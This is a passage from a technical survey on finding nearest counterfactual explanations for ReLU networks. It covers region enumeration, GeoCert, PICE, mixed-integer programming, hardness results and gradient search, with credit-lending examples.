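If the boundary distance is no larger than the face distance, the local answer is the nearest counterfactual overall, because a ball around the query with the boundary distance as its radius fits inside the region. The local formula is exact throughout that ball, so the ball can't contain a closer counterfactual. If the face distance is smaller, it is only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest counterfactual.

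In the two-unit network, both faces are 0.707 from the query under L2 and 1 under L1. The boundary is farther away, at 1.414 under L2 and 2 under L1, so the test fails for both distances. We can conclude only that no counterfactual is closer than 0.707 under L2 or 1 under L1. The local L2 answer was still correct, so a failed test does not mean the local answer is wrong. The test succeeds for the query (0.5, 1), which has the same pattern and a score of −0.5. Under L2, the boundary is 0.354 away and the nearest face is 1.06 away, so (0.75, 1.25) is the nearest counterfactual.

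The test rarely succeeds on ordinary networks. Croce and colleagues applied it under L2 to networks that classify handwritten digits, clothing and German traffic signs. With normal training, it certified at most 1.12% of the test images for any network, and none for the three convolutional networks. Their smallest fully connected networks had 1,024 hidden units, and therefore 1,024 possible faces, so it is not surprising that at least one face was nearly always closer than the boundary.

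They then trained networks with a penalty that pushes both the faces and the decision boundary away from the training points. For a traffic-sign network with one hidden layer, the share of certified images rose from 1.12% to 99.97%, and test error fell slightly. For the corresponding digit network, the share rose only from 0.02% to 0.20%. A developer can therefore sometimes train a network to be easier to explain exactly, but this does not help someone who has to explain an existing network.

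### Searching outwards from the query

When the test fails, the search has to leave the query's region. Croce and Hein found it impractical to start from a first counterfactual and follow the decision boundary through neighbouring regions, because the best point in a region typically lies where several faces meet. The number of regions around such a point grows roughly exponentially with the number of those faces, and all of these regions might lead to worse counterfactuals.

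Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, instead move outwards from the query in order of distance. Their algorithm, GeoCert, works as follows:

1. Compute the distance from the query to each face of its region, including any piece of the decision boundary inside it, and put the faces in a queue with the nearest first.
2. Take the nearest face from the queue.
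3. If it is a piece of the decision boundary, stop. Its closest point is the nearest counterfactual.
4. Otherwise, cross the face into the neighbouring region, add that region's faces to the queue and return to step 2.

Crossing a face normally switches exactly one unit, so the new activation pattern is the old one with that unit flipped. Finding the distance to a face takes a linear program under L1 and a quadratic program under L2, because the face is a flat region bounded by linear constraints.

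In the two-unit network under L2, the queue starts with two ordinary faces at 0.707 and a piece of the decision boundary at 1.414. Crossing the two faces leads to the regions with patterns (0, 0) and (1, 1). The region with pattern (1, 1) adds another piece of the boundary, at 1.5. The two new faces between regions are both at distance 1, at the point (0, −1) where all four regions meet. After processing them, the algorithm reaches the boundary piece at 1.414 and stops at the point (1, 1). Under L1, the ordinary faces are all at distance 1 and the boundary pieces are at 1.5 and 2, so the search stops at the point (1.5, 0).

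At every stage, the distance to the face at the front of the queue is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest counterfactual. Even if the search stops early, no change smaller than this bound can alter the decision. The first bound is the face distance from the test above, provided that the decision boundary is further away.

GeoCert must examine every region closer to the query than the nearest counterfactual, which in this example means all four. Jordan and colleagues reduce the work by skipping faces further from the query than a counterfactual already found. They also use a limit on how fast the score can change to rule out directions in which the boundary must be distant.

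Experiments compared GeoCert with integer programming, which represents each unit's state by a variable equal to 0 or 1. On two small networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, both methods found the same L2 distances. GeoCert took an average of 4.8 and 21.9 seconds per image, while integer programming took 4.0 and 5.8. On a third network, with three hidden layers of 20 units each, neither finished in five minutes, but GeoCert always proved a larger lower bound on the distance, for example 2.25 against 2.0. This comparison favours GeoCert somewhat, because the integer program tested only the distances 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on. The experiments covered L2 and L-infinity but not L1.

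A search can also order regions by the number of units that switch. Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, start from the query's pattern, try all patterns that differ in one unit, then in two, and stop at the first region that contains the desired decision. They do this to report the inequalities that separate the two regions, not to find the nearest point. The same search could miss the nearest L1 counterfactual. In the two-unit network, it would stop at once because the query's own region already contains counterfactuals, and would never reach (1.5, 0). Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, add that the number of differing units can understate how many faces a path has to cross, since it may have to cross one unit's bent surface more than once.

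### PICE: listing every region

*PICE* (Polyhedral-complex Informed Counterfactual Explanations; Villani, Albini and colleagues, 2024) presents a three-stage method that computes all the regions before searching for the nearest counterfactual. The polyhedral complex is the full set of regions and their faces.

The first stage finds every feasible pattern, meaning every pattern that some input produces. A network with N units has 2^N conceivable patterns, but many are infeasible because their inequalities contradict one another. PICE builds each layer's patterns one unit at a time, as a tree that splits into "on" and "off" branches at each unit. At each step, it uses a linear program to check whether the inequalities so far have a solution. If no input can put the first three units in the states 0, 1, 1, PICE drops that branch, which rules out both 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 1, 1. It then checks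 which patterns from different layers can occur together.

The second stage cuts the regions along the decision boundary so that every piece has a single decision. In the two-unit network, this divides the region with pattern (1, 0) along x₁ + x₂ = 2 and the region with pattern (1, 1) along x₁ = 1.5. The third stage searches all pieces with the desired decision for the point closest to the query.

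Villani and colleagues prove that PICE always returns an L2-nearest counterfactual if any counterfactual exists. The proof covers only L2, but the first two stages don't depend on the distance. Replacing the quadratic programs in the last stage with linear programs would therefore give the L1-nearest counterfactual from the same list of regions. The list doesn't depend on the query either, so a lender could compute it once and use it for every applicant. To get sparse counterfactuals, Villani and colleagues choose in advance which features may change, rather than use L1 distance.

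They tested PICE on four datasets about income and credit, with up to 1,000 rejected queries from each. Their networks had three layers of seven units. That makes 21 units and about 2.1 million conceivable patterns. These are some of the published results for Adult, a dataset for predicting income from census records, and for loans from Lending Club:

| Method | Adult: L2 distance | Adult: seconds | Adult: validity | Lending: L2 distance | Lending: seconds | Lending: validity |
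|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PICE | 0.064 | 63.5 | 100% | 0.015 | 41.8 | 100% |
| PICE (Fast) | 0.507 | 0.71 | 100% | 4.53 | 0.67 | 100% |
| Wachter and colleagues' search | 0.687 | 0.28 | 100% | 0.087 | 0.009 | 100% |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 0.335 | 0.19 | 87.8% | 0.021 | 0.095 | 81.9% |
| FAB attack | 0.128 | 0.0007 | 11.2% | 0.036 | 0.001 | 17.8% |

On Adult, Wachter and colleagues' search returned counterfactuals almost eleven times as far away as the true nearest ones, but it was over 200 times faster. The last two methods come from research on adversarial perturbations. Their average distances include only the queries for which they found a valid counterfactual, so FAB's 0.128 is an average over about a ninth of the queries.

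The distances also treat categories as continuous. The data represent a category such as marital status by several inputs, one of which is 1 while the rest are 0. The L2-nearest counterfactual may raise one of these inputs by 0.03, which doesn't correspond to any real category. Villani and colleagues therefore rounded each counterfactual to real categories and measured it again, counting 1 for each changed category and using L2 for the other features. On Adult, the average was then 6.76 for PICE and 7.01 for Wachter and colleagues' search, a difference of about 4%. The rounding selects the category whose input rose most, however small the rise, which may explain why these distances are so large for every method. PICE's guarantee applies to the point before rounding, so the rounded point may not be the nearest counterfactual with real categories.

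PICE (Fast) samples points around the query, runs the network on them to find their patterns, and searches only the regions that contain at least one sample, so it doesn't have to list all the regions. On the Lending data, its counterfactuals were on average about 310 times as far away as the true nearest ones. A variant that searched only regions containing real data points found counterfactuals at the same average distance as the full method's on both datasets and took about half a second.

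Villani and colleagues give a lower bound on the probability that random samples reach every region, but the printed formula can't be right. Suppose there are two regions, and one fills 1% of the space. Ten uniform samples reach both about 10% of the time, but the formula gives a lower bound of 99.8%. A simpler bound does hold. If every region fills at least a fraction q of the space, k uniform samples miss a particular region with probability at most (1 − q)^k, so they reach all m regions with probability at least 1 − m(1 − q)^k. With a million regions, q can be at most one in a million, and this bound is uninformative until there are many millions of samples.

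Sampling can still work well if earlier results guide the choice of later regions. Croce and Hein's method solves the quadratic program in randomly chosen regions, then chooses further regions near the best counterfactuals found so far. On two small digit classifiers with 50 and 65 hidden units, it found the exact L2 optimum for all 50 test images, checking at most 1,531 regions and taking about two seconds or less per image. However, confirming that these answers were optimal required comparing them with the results of an exact method.

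### How many regions there are

For a network with one hidden layer, simple counting gives the number of regions. If the layer has n units, the input has d features and the weights are in no special arrangement, the number of regions is

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of n. Sixteen units make 2,517 regions with four features and 6,885 with five. In deeper networks, the number depends on the weights. Gaines and Bi counted the regions of networks trained on synthetic data, with these averages for layers of 16 units:

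| Hidden layers | Regions with 4 features | Regions with 5 features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,517 | 6,885 |
| 2 | 42,243 | 269,000 |
| 3 | 223,000 | 1.78 million |
| 4 | 624,000 | 5.03 million |

These are tiny fractions of the 2^64 conceivable patterns of the deepest networks, but five million quadratic programs are still a lot to solve for one applicant. The number of neighbours per region grows much more slowly. Gaines and Bi prove that, except for unusual choices of weights, a region has on average at most twice as many neighbours as there are features, or 16 for eight features, whatever the network's width and depth. This helps outward search, although they also found that regions containing training data tend to have more neighbours than that.

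Gaines and Bi tried to list every linear region of a 128-unit network that predicts California house prices from eight features, but stopped after eight million regions. In May 2026, Woods and colleagues concluded that listing every region is generally infeasible, even for small networks.

That now looks too pessimistic. In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) published a much faster method in November, developed to prove that control systems are stable. It finds the regions of the first layer, then divides each one separately according to the next layer, so many processors can work in parallel without checking one another's results. It listed all 6.37 million regions of a network with eight inputs and 512 units in under 16 minutes on a 64-core processor, while two competing tools failed to finish within an hour.

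A network's size is a poor guide to its number of regions. Another network in the same tests had eight inputs and 128 units, like the house-price network, but only 734 regions. Part of the difference may be that Yarbrough and colleagues count only regions within set limits on the inputs, whereas Gaines and Bi searched the whole input space. A lender would normally set such limits anyway, to exclude negative ages and implausibly high incomes.

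Credit data often have many more inputs, especially when each categorical variable is encoded as several inputs. Yarbrough and colleagues expect their way of finding faces to lose its advantage as the number of inputs grows. PICE could handle such data partly because its networks had only seven units in the first layer, which can produce at most 2^7 = 128 activation patterns however many inputs there are. In the worst case, counting the regions is already intractable for one hidden layer, and Artelt and colleagues prove that even approximating the nearest counterfactual of a ReLU network can be hard.

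Exact search is more advanced for models built from many decision trees. *Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, 2026) divides the inputs of such a model into boxes, each with a single decision, and arranges the boxes in a search tree. After this one-time preparation, the method finds an exact nearest counterfactual within milliseconds. The distance to a box is easy to calculate one feature at a time. The regions of a ReLU network have slanted faces, so even after they have all been listed, calculating the distance to each one generally requires solving a linear or quadratic program.

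## Integer programming and the limits of exact search

PICE lists a network's linear regions and then searches them one by one. Integer programming avoids the list by putting the whole network into a single optimisation problem, with a binary variable for the state of each unit. A solver then looks for the best activation pattern and input together. It can often rule out most patterns without examining them, but there is strong theoretical evidence that no method is fast on every ReLU network.

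### One 0/1 variable per unit

Take a ReLU unit with total z and output a = max(0, z). Suppose z always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Let s be 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Four linear inequalities then determine the output:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·s and a ≤ z − l·(1 − s).

If s = 1, the last inequality becomes a ≤ z, which together with a ≥ z forces a = z. If s = 0, the third becomes a ≤ 0, so a = 0. The remaining inequalities allow s = 1 only when z ≥ 0 and s = 0 only when z ≤ 0.

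In *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (2020), Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues took this encoding from verification research, where the goal is to prove that no small change to an input can alter a network's decision.

The two-unit network from the previous section has the score max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 1) + max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 1) − 3. Both features stay between −2 and 2, so the first unit's total lies in [−3, 5] and the second's in [−5, 3]. For the query (0, 0), each change equals the feature's new value, and the L1 problem is to minimise t₁ + t₂ subject to these constraints:

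- −t₁ ≤ x₁ ≤ t₁ and −t₂ ≤ x₂ ≤ t₂
- −2 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2 and −2 ≤ x₂ ≤ 2
- a₁ ≥ 0, a₁ ≥ x₁ + x₂ + 1, a₁ ≤ 5s₁ and a₁ ≤ x₁ + x₂ + 1 + 3(1 − s₁)
- a₂ ≥ 0, a₂ ≥ x₁ − x₂ − 1, a₂ ≤ 3s₂ and a₂ ≤ x₁ − x₂ − 1 + 5(1 − s₂)
- a₁ + a₂ ≥ 3
- s₁ and s₂ are each 0 or 1.

As before, t₁ and t₂ equal the absolute changes at the minimum. Everything except the last line is linear, so this is a mixed-integer linear program. Its solution is (1.5, 0), with both units on and outputs of 2.5 and 0.5.

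The L2 version drops t₁ and t₂ and minimises x₁² + x₂² under the remaining constraints. This is a mixed-integer quadratic program, and its solution is (1, 1), with only the first unit on.

Minimising the L0 count, the number of features changed, requires one more 0/1 variable per feature. Here the constraints −2v₁ ≤ x₁ ≤ 2v₁ and −2v₂ ≤ x₂ ≤ 2v₂ let a feature change only if its v is 1, and the objective is to minimise v₁ + v₂. The smallest count is 1, and many answers achieve it. With x₂ left at 0, x₁ can take any value from 1.5 to 2, and with x₁ left at 0, x₂ can be 2.

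L1 probably has a practical advantage over L2 in integer programming. Justin, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-Integer Optimization for Responsible Machine Learning*, give the rule of thumb that mixed-integer linear programs are generally much easier to solve than quadratic ones.

Many networks end with a sigmoid, a smooth function that turns the score into a probability. Linear inequalities cannot express this function exactly. *CONFEX* (2025), a method that adds statistical guarantees to counterfactuals, leaves the sigmoid out of the program because the score alone determines the decision.

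### Branch and bound

A network with 50 units has 2^50 conceivable patterns, far too many to try one by one. Solvers therefore use branch and bound. They start with a relaxed problem, an ordinary linear or quadratic program in which each s can take any value from 0 to 1. The relaxed problem allows every solution the original allows, so its smallest distance is a lower bound on the true smallest distance.

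If some s comes out as a fraction, the solver splits the problem into two branches, one with s = 0 and one with s = 1, and relaxes each in turn. It discards a branch if the relaxed problem has no solution, or if its lower bound is no better than a counterfactual already found. This is one way the search can go for the two-unit network under L1:

| States fixed | Lower bound | What the solver does |
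|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | splits on the first unit |
| s₁ = 0 | no solution | discards the branch |
| s₁ = 1 | 0.36 | splits on the second unit |
| s₁ = 1, s₂ = 1 | 1.5 | keeps the counterfactual (1.5, 0) |
| s₁ = 1, s₂ = 0 | 2 | discards the branch, since 1.5 is better |

That makes five linear programs for a network with four regions, so branch and bound saves no work here. But in a network with 50 units, discarding a branch after fixing ten of them eliminates 2^40 patterns.

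The first lower bound is zero because the relaxed problem accepts the query itself as a counterfactual. At (0, 0) the units really output 1 and 0, which is well short of the required total of 3. With fractional values of s, the inequalities allow outputs of up to 2.5 and 1.5. In general, they allow any output up to

u(z − l)/(u − l),

which is a straight line from zero at z = l to u at z = u. The wider the bounds on z, the further this line lies above the true output and the weaker the lower bound on the distance. Justin and colleagues note that the strength of the relaxation often predicts how hard a mixed-integer problem is better than the number of variables or constraints does.

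### Tighter bounds

Limiting the distance tightens the bounds on the units. Suppose the solver has found (0, 2), at L1 distance 2. Any closer counterfactual has |x₁| + |x₂| < 2, so the totals must lie in [−1, 3] and [−3, 1]. With these bounds, the first relaxed problem gives a lower bound of 1 instead of 0.

If the search covers only inputs within distance 1, the totals lie in [0, 2] and [−2, 0]. The first unit is then always on and the second always off, so neither needs a 0/1 variable. The score is at most −1 for all these inputs, which proves that no counterfactual lies within distance 1.

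The bounds have to be correct as well as tight. An upper bound of 0.4 on the second unit would exclude (1.5, 0), where that unit outputs 0.5. The program would then return (1.5, 0.1), which is a valid counterfactual but not the nearest one.

Interval arithmetic is the quickest way to get valid bounds. For a unit's lower bound, it multiplies each positive weight by the smallest value its input can take and each negative weight by the largest, then adds the results and the unit's bias. For the upper bound, it swaps smallest and largest. Repeating this layer by layer bounds the whole network, but the bounds quickly become loose.

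Mohammadi and colleagues use a small network with no ReLUs to show why interval arithmetic can give loose bounds. Each of its two inputs lies between −1 and 2. One unit computes x₁ + x₂, another computes −x₁ − x₂, and the output is their sum. The output is always zero, but interval arithmetic bounds the units by [−2, 4] and [−4, 2] and therefore the output by [−6, 6]. It adds the largest values of the two units even though no input produces both.

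Linear programming avoids this by keeping the equations of the earlier layers as constraints. For a network with ReLUs, Mohammadi and colleagues replace each unit's exact inequalities with a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and the straight line that bounds a from above. They solve two linear programs per unit, one for the largest total and one for the smallest. This takes longer than interval arithmetic but can fix the state of many more units.

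They also add the distance limit to these linear programs. In the two-unit network, a limit of 1 keeps each feature between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic on those ranges alone gives totals of [−1, 3] and [−3, 1], which leaves both units undecided. Adding the constraint |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1 gives the bounds that fix them.

### Categories and ordered levels

PICE treated categories as continuous and rounded them afterwards, so its guarantee did not apply to the rounded answer. An integer program can require valid categories from the start. A feature with k categories becomes k variables, each 0 or 1, that must add up to 1.

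An ordinal feature, such as level of education, becomes k variables with f₁ ≥ f₂ ≥ … ≥ f_k. With four levels, the second is (1, 1, 0, 0) and the third is (1, 1, 1, 0). Other restrictions are just as easy to add. For example, one inequality stops a person's age from falling.

Mohammadi and colleagues measure L1 distance on such mixed data as an average over the features. A numeric feature contributes its change divided by its range, an ordinal feature contributes the number of levels moved divided by k, and a categorical feature contributes 1 if it changes. Changing job type therefore counts as much as moving a salary from the lowest value in its range to the highest. The integer program finds the true minimum of this distance, but how readily explanations change categories still depends on the choice of scale.

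Solving the integer program repeatedly, each time requiring the new counterfactual to be at least a set distance from all earlier ones, gives a person several options. Each repetition adds constraints and so takes longer.

### MACE and the integer programs that followed

*Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) introduced MACE, which replaces the minimisation with a series of yes-or-no questions. MACE translates the model into a logical formula, in which each ReLU unit with input z and output a contributes the condition that either a = z and z ≥ 0, or a = 0 and z < 0. It then adds the condition that the distance is below a chosen limit and passes the formula to a satisfiability solver, which either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist.

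Binary search halves the range containing the smallest counterfactual distance with each test. In the two-unit network, no input is more than 4 from the query under L1, so the first test is at 2. There is a counterfactual within 2, none within 1, one within 1.5, and none within 1.25 or 1.375. After these five tests, the smallest distance must be more than 1.375 and at most 1.5. Karimi and colleagues scale all distances to lie between 0 and 1, so ten tests are enough to get within 0.001 of the smallest distance.

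The same procedure works for decision trees, random forests and logistic regression, because MACE can translate any model written as a simple program with branches. But Mohammadi and colleagues report that the solver may never finish even on networks with about 20 units, since each either-or condition can double the number of cases.

They developed three faster variants:

- MIP-SAT keeps the satisfiability solver, but first computes bounds and removes the either-or condition of every unit whose state is fixed.
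- MIP-EXP uses an integer program to look for the desired decision within a distance limit, and stops as soon as it finds an input with that decision.
- MIP-OBJ minimises the distance directly, like the program for the two-unit network above.

MIP-SAT and MIP-EXP start with a very small limit and double it until they find a counterfactual, then use binary search on the last interval. Starting small helps because tight limits fix more units, as the limit of 1 did in the two-unit network.

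The main experiment used networks with two hidden layers of ten units, on the Adult, Credit and COMPAS datasets (COMPAS contains records of US defendants, used to predict reoffending). Mohammadi and colleagues generated counterfactuals for 500 queries in each setting under L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity. Where all the methods finished, the new variants achieved distances similar to MACE's and were considerably faster. MACE and MIP-SAT ran out of time on some queries and could not handle L2 on Adult or Credit, whereas the two integer programs could.

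Mohammadi and colleagues also compared MIP-OBJ with DiCE, a gradient-based method, under L1. MIP-OBJ found closer counterfactuals in less time, and DiCE found none for two of the 500 Adult queries.

Larger networks caused numerical problems. On COMPAS networks of increasing depth, with 50 queries for each size, MIP-OBJ returned a counterfactual for 99.1% of queries on average, DiCE for 96.4% and MIP-EXP for 93.7%. In theory MIP-EXP should never fail, but it failed more often than DiCE, which is a heuristic. On Credit and Adult, both integer programs returned a counterfactual for every query.

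Mohammadi and colleagues attribute the failures to numerical instability in the solver, which can also make the distances too large. MIP-EXP's distances were more stable, and they suggest checking the two programs' results against each other. Running the network on a returned counterfactual shows whether it is valid, but not whether the solver missed a closer one.

### What "exact" guarantees

Mohammadi and colleagues describe their counterfactuals as optimal, but Villani and colleagues, who developed PICE, say that the method does not guarantee a minimal change. The descriptions differ because the method finds the minimal distance only to within a tolerance, ε. MIP-EXP stops when its binary search has narrowed the distance to an interval of width ε. MIP-OBJ stops when the solver has proved that no counterfactual is more than ε closer than the best one found.

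Apart from numerical errors, the answer is therefore at most ε further away than the nearest counterfactual. The user can make ε very small, but the search then takes longer. Numerical solvers for the quadratic programs in PICE also stop at some tolerance, so in practice the difference between the two guarantees is small.

However, counterfactuals at nearly the same distance can give very different explanations. In the two-unit network, the L2-nearest counterfactual is (1, 1), at distance 1.414, and (1.5, 0) is at 1.5. With a tolerance of 0.1, a solver could return either one. The first changes both features and the second changes only one, so comparing the sparsity of L1 and L2 explanations needs a much smaller tolerance.

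### How large the network can be

In the 2019 comparison with GeoCert, integer programming failed to finish within five minutes on a network with 60 hidden units. It can now handle larger networks. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, report that better algorithms and hardware have made solvers for mixed-integer linear programs a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s.

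*DASH* (Pal, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest recent figures, comparing a fast heuristic with exact solvers. The tests used networks with 2 to 32 layers of 64 units and four tabular datasets, including Adult and COMPAS. An exact solver proved the smallest distance within its time limit in 3,448 of 9,000 cases (38%), across L1, L2 and L-infinity combined.

If the cases were divided equally among the five depths, only 1,800 involved the smallest networks, with 128 units, and at least 1,648 of the proven cases came from networks with 256 units or more. But the solver didn't finish in most cases, so a lender with a network of this size can't count on an exact answer for every applicant.

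Image classifiers have many more inputs. In *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks*, Pham, Ren and colleagues (2025) used networks with up to 256 hidden units and 784 input pixels. They searched within an L1 distance of about 5 from the original image for any input that the network assigned to a chosen other class, which is easier than finding the nearest one. Some searches on handwritten digits still did not finish in 300 seconds.

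They found that it often helps to delete most of the network's connections, solve the integer program for the reduced network and check each solution on the original. With 90% of the connections removed from each layer and no retraining, this was faster in 92.5% of the problems, even though the reduced networks classified images little better than chance. The check ensures that a counterfactual is valid, but the method gives no guarantee about its distance from the original input.

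*FocusBranch* (2026) uses L0 distance, the number of pixels changed, and applies branch and bound to prove that changing a given number of pixels cannot alter a decision. Its tests, on a network with 512 units, excluded images for which a successful change of that size was already known. The method completed the proof for all 90 remaining images at three pixels, but for only 29 of the 46 remaining at six pixels.

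A different guarantee can take less computation to provide. Ignatiev and colleagues compute explanations that list some features to change and some to keep, and that guarantee a different decision whatever values the other features take. In their example from the first section, the classifier outputs 1 if the first two features are both 1 or if the third is 1, and the query is (1, 0, 0). One explanation is "if the second feature had been 1 and the first had stayed at 1", which holds for either value of the third feature. In their experiments on tree ensembles and ReLU networks, these explanations were quick enough to compute for practical use. Each explanation covers a set of inputs, but that set may not include the nearest counterfactual.

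Integer programming can handle far more features than listing the regions can, but it starts again for each query. For a network with few features and many applicants, listing the regions once may be the better choice.

### Why no method is fast on every network

An algorithm is polynomial-time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Polynomial-time algorithms can find the nearest counterfactuals for linear models and single decision trees. For ReLU networks, deciding whether there is a counterfactual within distance k is NP-complete.

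A "yes" answer is easy to check by running the network on the proposed input and measuring its distance from the original. NP is the class of problems with this property, and this problem is NP-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as any other in the class. So no polynomial-time algorithm can find the nearest counterfactual for every ReLU network unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve.

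Mohammadi and colleagues credit Katz and colleagues with the corresponding proof for verification, from 2017. Artelt and colleagues attribute the result for counterfactuals to a 2020 paper by Barceló, Monet and colleagues. Artelt and colleagues also report that the problem becomes NP-complete even for a linear model if a ReLU network determines which counterfactuals are plausible.

Artelt and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Weng and colleagues showing that, in the worst case, even a nearly closest counterfactual under L1 is hard to find. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a distance much below ln n times the smallest one for every ReLU network with n units. For 1,000 units, ln n is about 6.9, but the theorem describes how the limit grows with n and does not give an exact figure for any one size.

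In January 2026, Artelt and colleagues proved a much stronger result for a slightly different problem with binary inputs. This version minimises the squared error in the output plus a multiple of the distance, as Wachter and colleagues proposed, instead of requiring the desired output. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a sum within a factor of 2^p(n) of the smallest possible, even with a single hidden layer, where p is any polynomial and n is the number of units.

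The proof uses 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "x₁ is false, or x₂ is true, or x₃ is false", and the task is to find values that satisfy every clause. Artelt and colleagues turn any such formula into a network:

1. Each variable gets two inputs, one that stands for "true" and one for "false".
2. Each clause gets a hidden unit that outputs a huge number M if none of the clause's three inputs is on, and 0 otherwise.
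3. Each variable also gets a hidden unit that outputs M if both of its inputs are on, and 0 otherwise.
4. The network adds up the outputs of the hidden units.

The network outputs 0 if its inputs satisfy the formula and at least M if they don't. The query has every input off, and the desired output is 0. If the formula can be satisfied, an input that satisfies it has zero error, so the smallest possible sum of distance and squared error is at most the largest possible distance. If the formula can't be satisfied, the squared error alone is at least M² for every input.

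M is large enough that M² exceeds 2^p(n) times the largest distance. An algorithm with the promised accuracy must therefore return a satisfying assignment whenever one exists, so it would solve 3-SAT.

This construction needs enormous weights. To rule out a factor of 2^100, M must exceed 10^15, and ordinary training doesn't produce weights that large. The theorem is about worst-case networks, so it doesn't predict how well approximate methods do on a typical credit model. Artelt and colleagues make a similar point and call for more work on average cases. They also suggest that some types of model may be unsuitable for applications that need guaranteed nearest counterfactuals.

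### What remains open for continuous inputs

Features such as income and savings can take many more values than 0 and 1. Artelt and colleagues say their theorems do not cover continuous features and describe the complexity of such cases as largely unexplored.

The exact problem, at least, remains hard, because 3-SAT can be reduced to it. Suppose each input x can take any value from 0 to 1 and has the penalty x − max(0, 2x − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. Each clause of a 3-SAT formula adds the penalty max(0, 1 − the sum of its three terms), where an unnegated variable contributes x and a negated one contributes 1 − x. The score is minus the total penalty. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can compute this score, which reaches zero only when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is satisfied.

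When continuous inputs are limited to a range, it is NP-hard to find any counterfactual, even a distant one. This holds for both L1 and L2 because the hardness argument doesn't use distance.

The argument holds only if the number of features grows with the formula. If the number of features d is fixed, a network with one hidden layer of n units divides the input space into at most about n^d regions, so searching all of them takes polynomial time, though it may still be too slow in practice.

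An ordinary lender has usually approved some applicants already, so it can easily find a valid counterfactual but has difficulty finding a near one. How close a fast method can be expected to get to the nearest counterfactual on a trained network is still an open problem. Artelt and colleagues say that for many gradient-based methods it remains unclear how near to optimal the explanations are.

### Nearest-neighbour classifiers

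In another kind of model, the k-nearest-neighbour classifier, the choice of distance does seem to decide whether exact search is feasible. This classifier gives an input the majority class among its k closest training examples. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026) prove in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* that, for continuous features and any fixed k, finding the nearest counterfactual takes polynomial time under L2 but is NP-complete under L1.

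Under L2, the points equally far from two examples form a flat surface, so the inputs with a given class form a collection of flat-sided sets. Suppose k = 1 and a bank has 1,000 past applicants, 300 of whom it approved. For each approved applicant, 700 linear inequalities describe the set of inputs closer to that applicant than to any refused one. Finding the nearest counterfactual for a refused applicant then means solving 300 quadratic programs, one for each approved applicant. Under L1, the equidistant surfaces bend, so this method no longer works.

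The method soon becomes impractical as k grows. The general upper bound on the number of sets is the number of examples raised to the power 2k, or 10^18 for 1,000 examples and k = 3. Barceló and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth with k.

Barceló and colleagues use the same distance to classify inputs and to measure how far away a counterfactual is. The difficulty under L1 comes from the classifier's curved regions, so their result does not show that L1 explanations are harder to compute than L2 ones. If a classifier uses L2 to find neighbours but the applicant wants the L1-nearest counterfactual, the sets still have flat sides, linear programs can replace the quadratic ones, and the problem still takes polynomial time for fixed k. In a ReLU network, every region has flat sides under either distance, and the problem is difficult because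 there can be so many regions.

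## Approximate search by gradients and sampling

Approximate methods can give a refused applicant an answer when an exact solver doesn't finish in time. They run the network on a series of candidate inputs and return the closest one they find that gets the desired decision. Unlike exact methods, they can't prove that no closer one exists.

### The penalised objective

Wachter and colleagues turn the requirement h(x′) = y′ into a penalty and minimise

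λ(score of x′ − target)² + d(x, x′),

where λ sets how much missing the target counts. The search is a loop:

1. Start from a random x′ and a small λ.
2. Take gradient steps. Each step calculates how the objective changes with each feature and moves every feature slightly in the direction that lowers it.
3. If the score is still too far from the target, increase λ and return to step 2.
4. Repeat from other random starts and keep the best result.

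The optimisers that train networks can also run this loop. Wachter and colleagues used Adam, a common one that adapts the step size for each feature.

The linear model with w = (3, 4) and a shortfall of r = 10 shows why λ has to grow. The score must rise by 10, and the table lists how much it rises at the minimum of the objective.

| λ | Gained under squared L2 | Gained under L1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 0 |
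| 0.1 | 7.143 | 8.75 |
| 1 | 9.615 | 9.875 |
| 10 | 9.960 | 9.988 |
| 100 | 9.996 | 9.999 |

Under squared L2, the remaining gap is r/(1 + λ‖w‖₂²), which is 10/(1 + 25λ) here. Under L1, each unit of movement in the second feature adds 1 to the distance and lowers the penalty at a rate of 2λ × gap × 4. Moving therefore reduces the total only while the gap exceeds 1/(8λ), and the search stops there. Since the gap starts at 10, the input stays unchanged until λ exceeds 1/80, or 0.0125. Squared L2 has no such threshold because a small first step adds almost nothing to the squared distance.

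For any finite λ, the model's output at the minimum falls short of the target. If the target is the decision threshold itself, the minimum is always slightly on the wrong side of the boundary, so the target must be set a little past the threshold.

Starting with a huge λ causes a different problem. With λ = 40 and squared L2, plain gradient descent on this model is stable only with steps smaller than about 0.001. At that step size, any part of the random starting change that doesn't affect the score shrinks by only 0.2% per step, so 82% of it remains after 100 steps. The search would reach the boundary quickly, but far from the nearest point.

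### Why the starting point matters

On a ReLU network, the gradient gives only the weights of the current linear region. The two-unit network from the earlier sections has the score max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 1) + max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 1) − 3. At the query (0, 0), both features have a weight of 1, so gradient steps under L1 move both equally and end near (1, 1), at distance 2. A search that starts at (2, 0) moves x₁ back and ends near (1.5, 0), the true nearest point.

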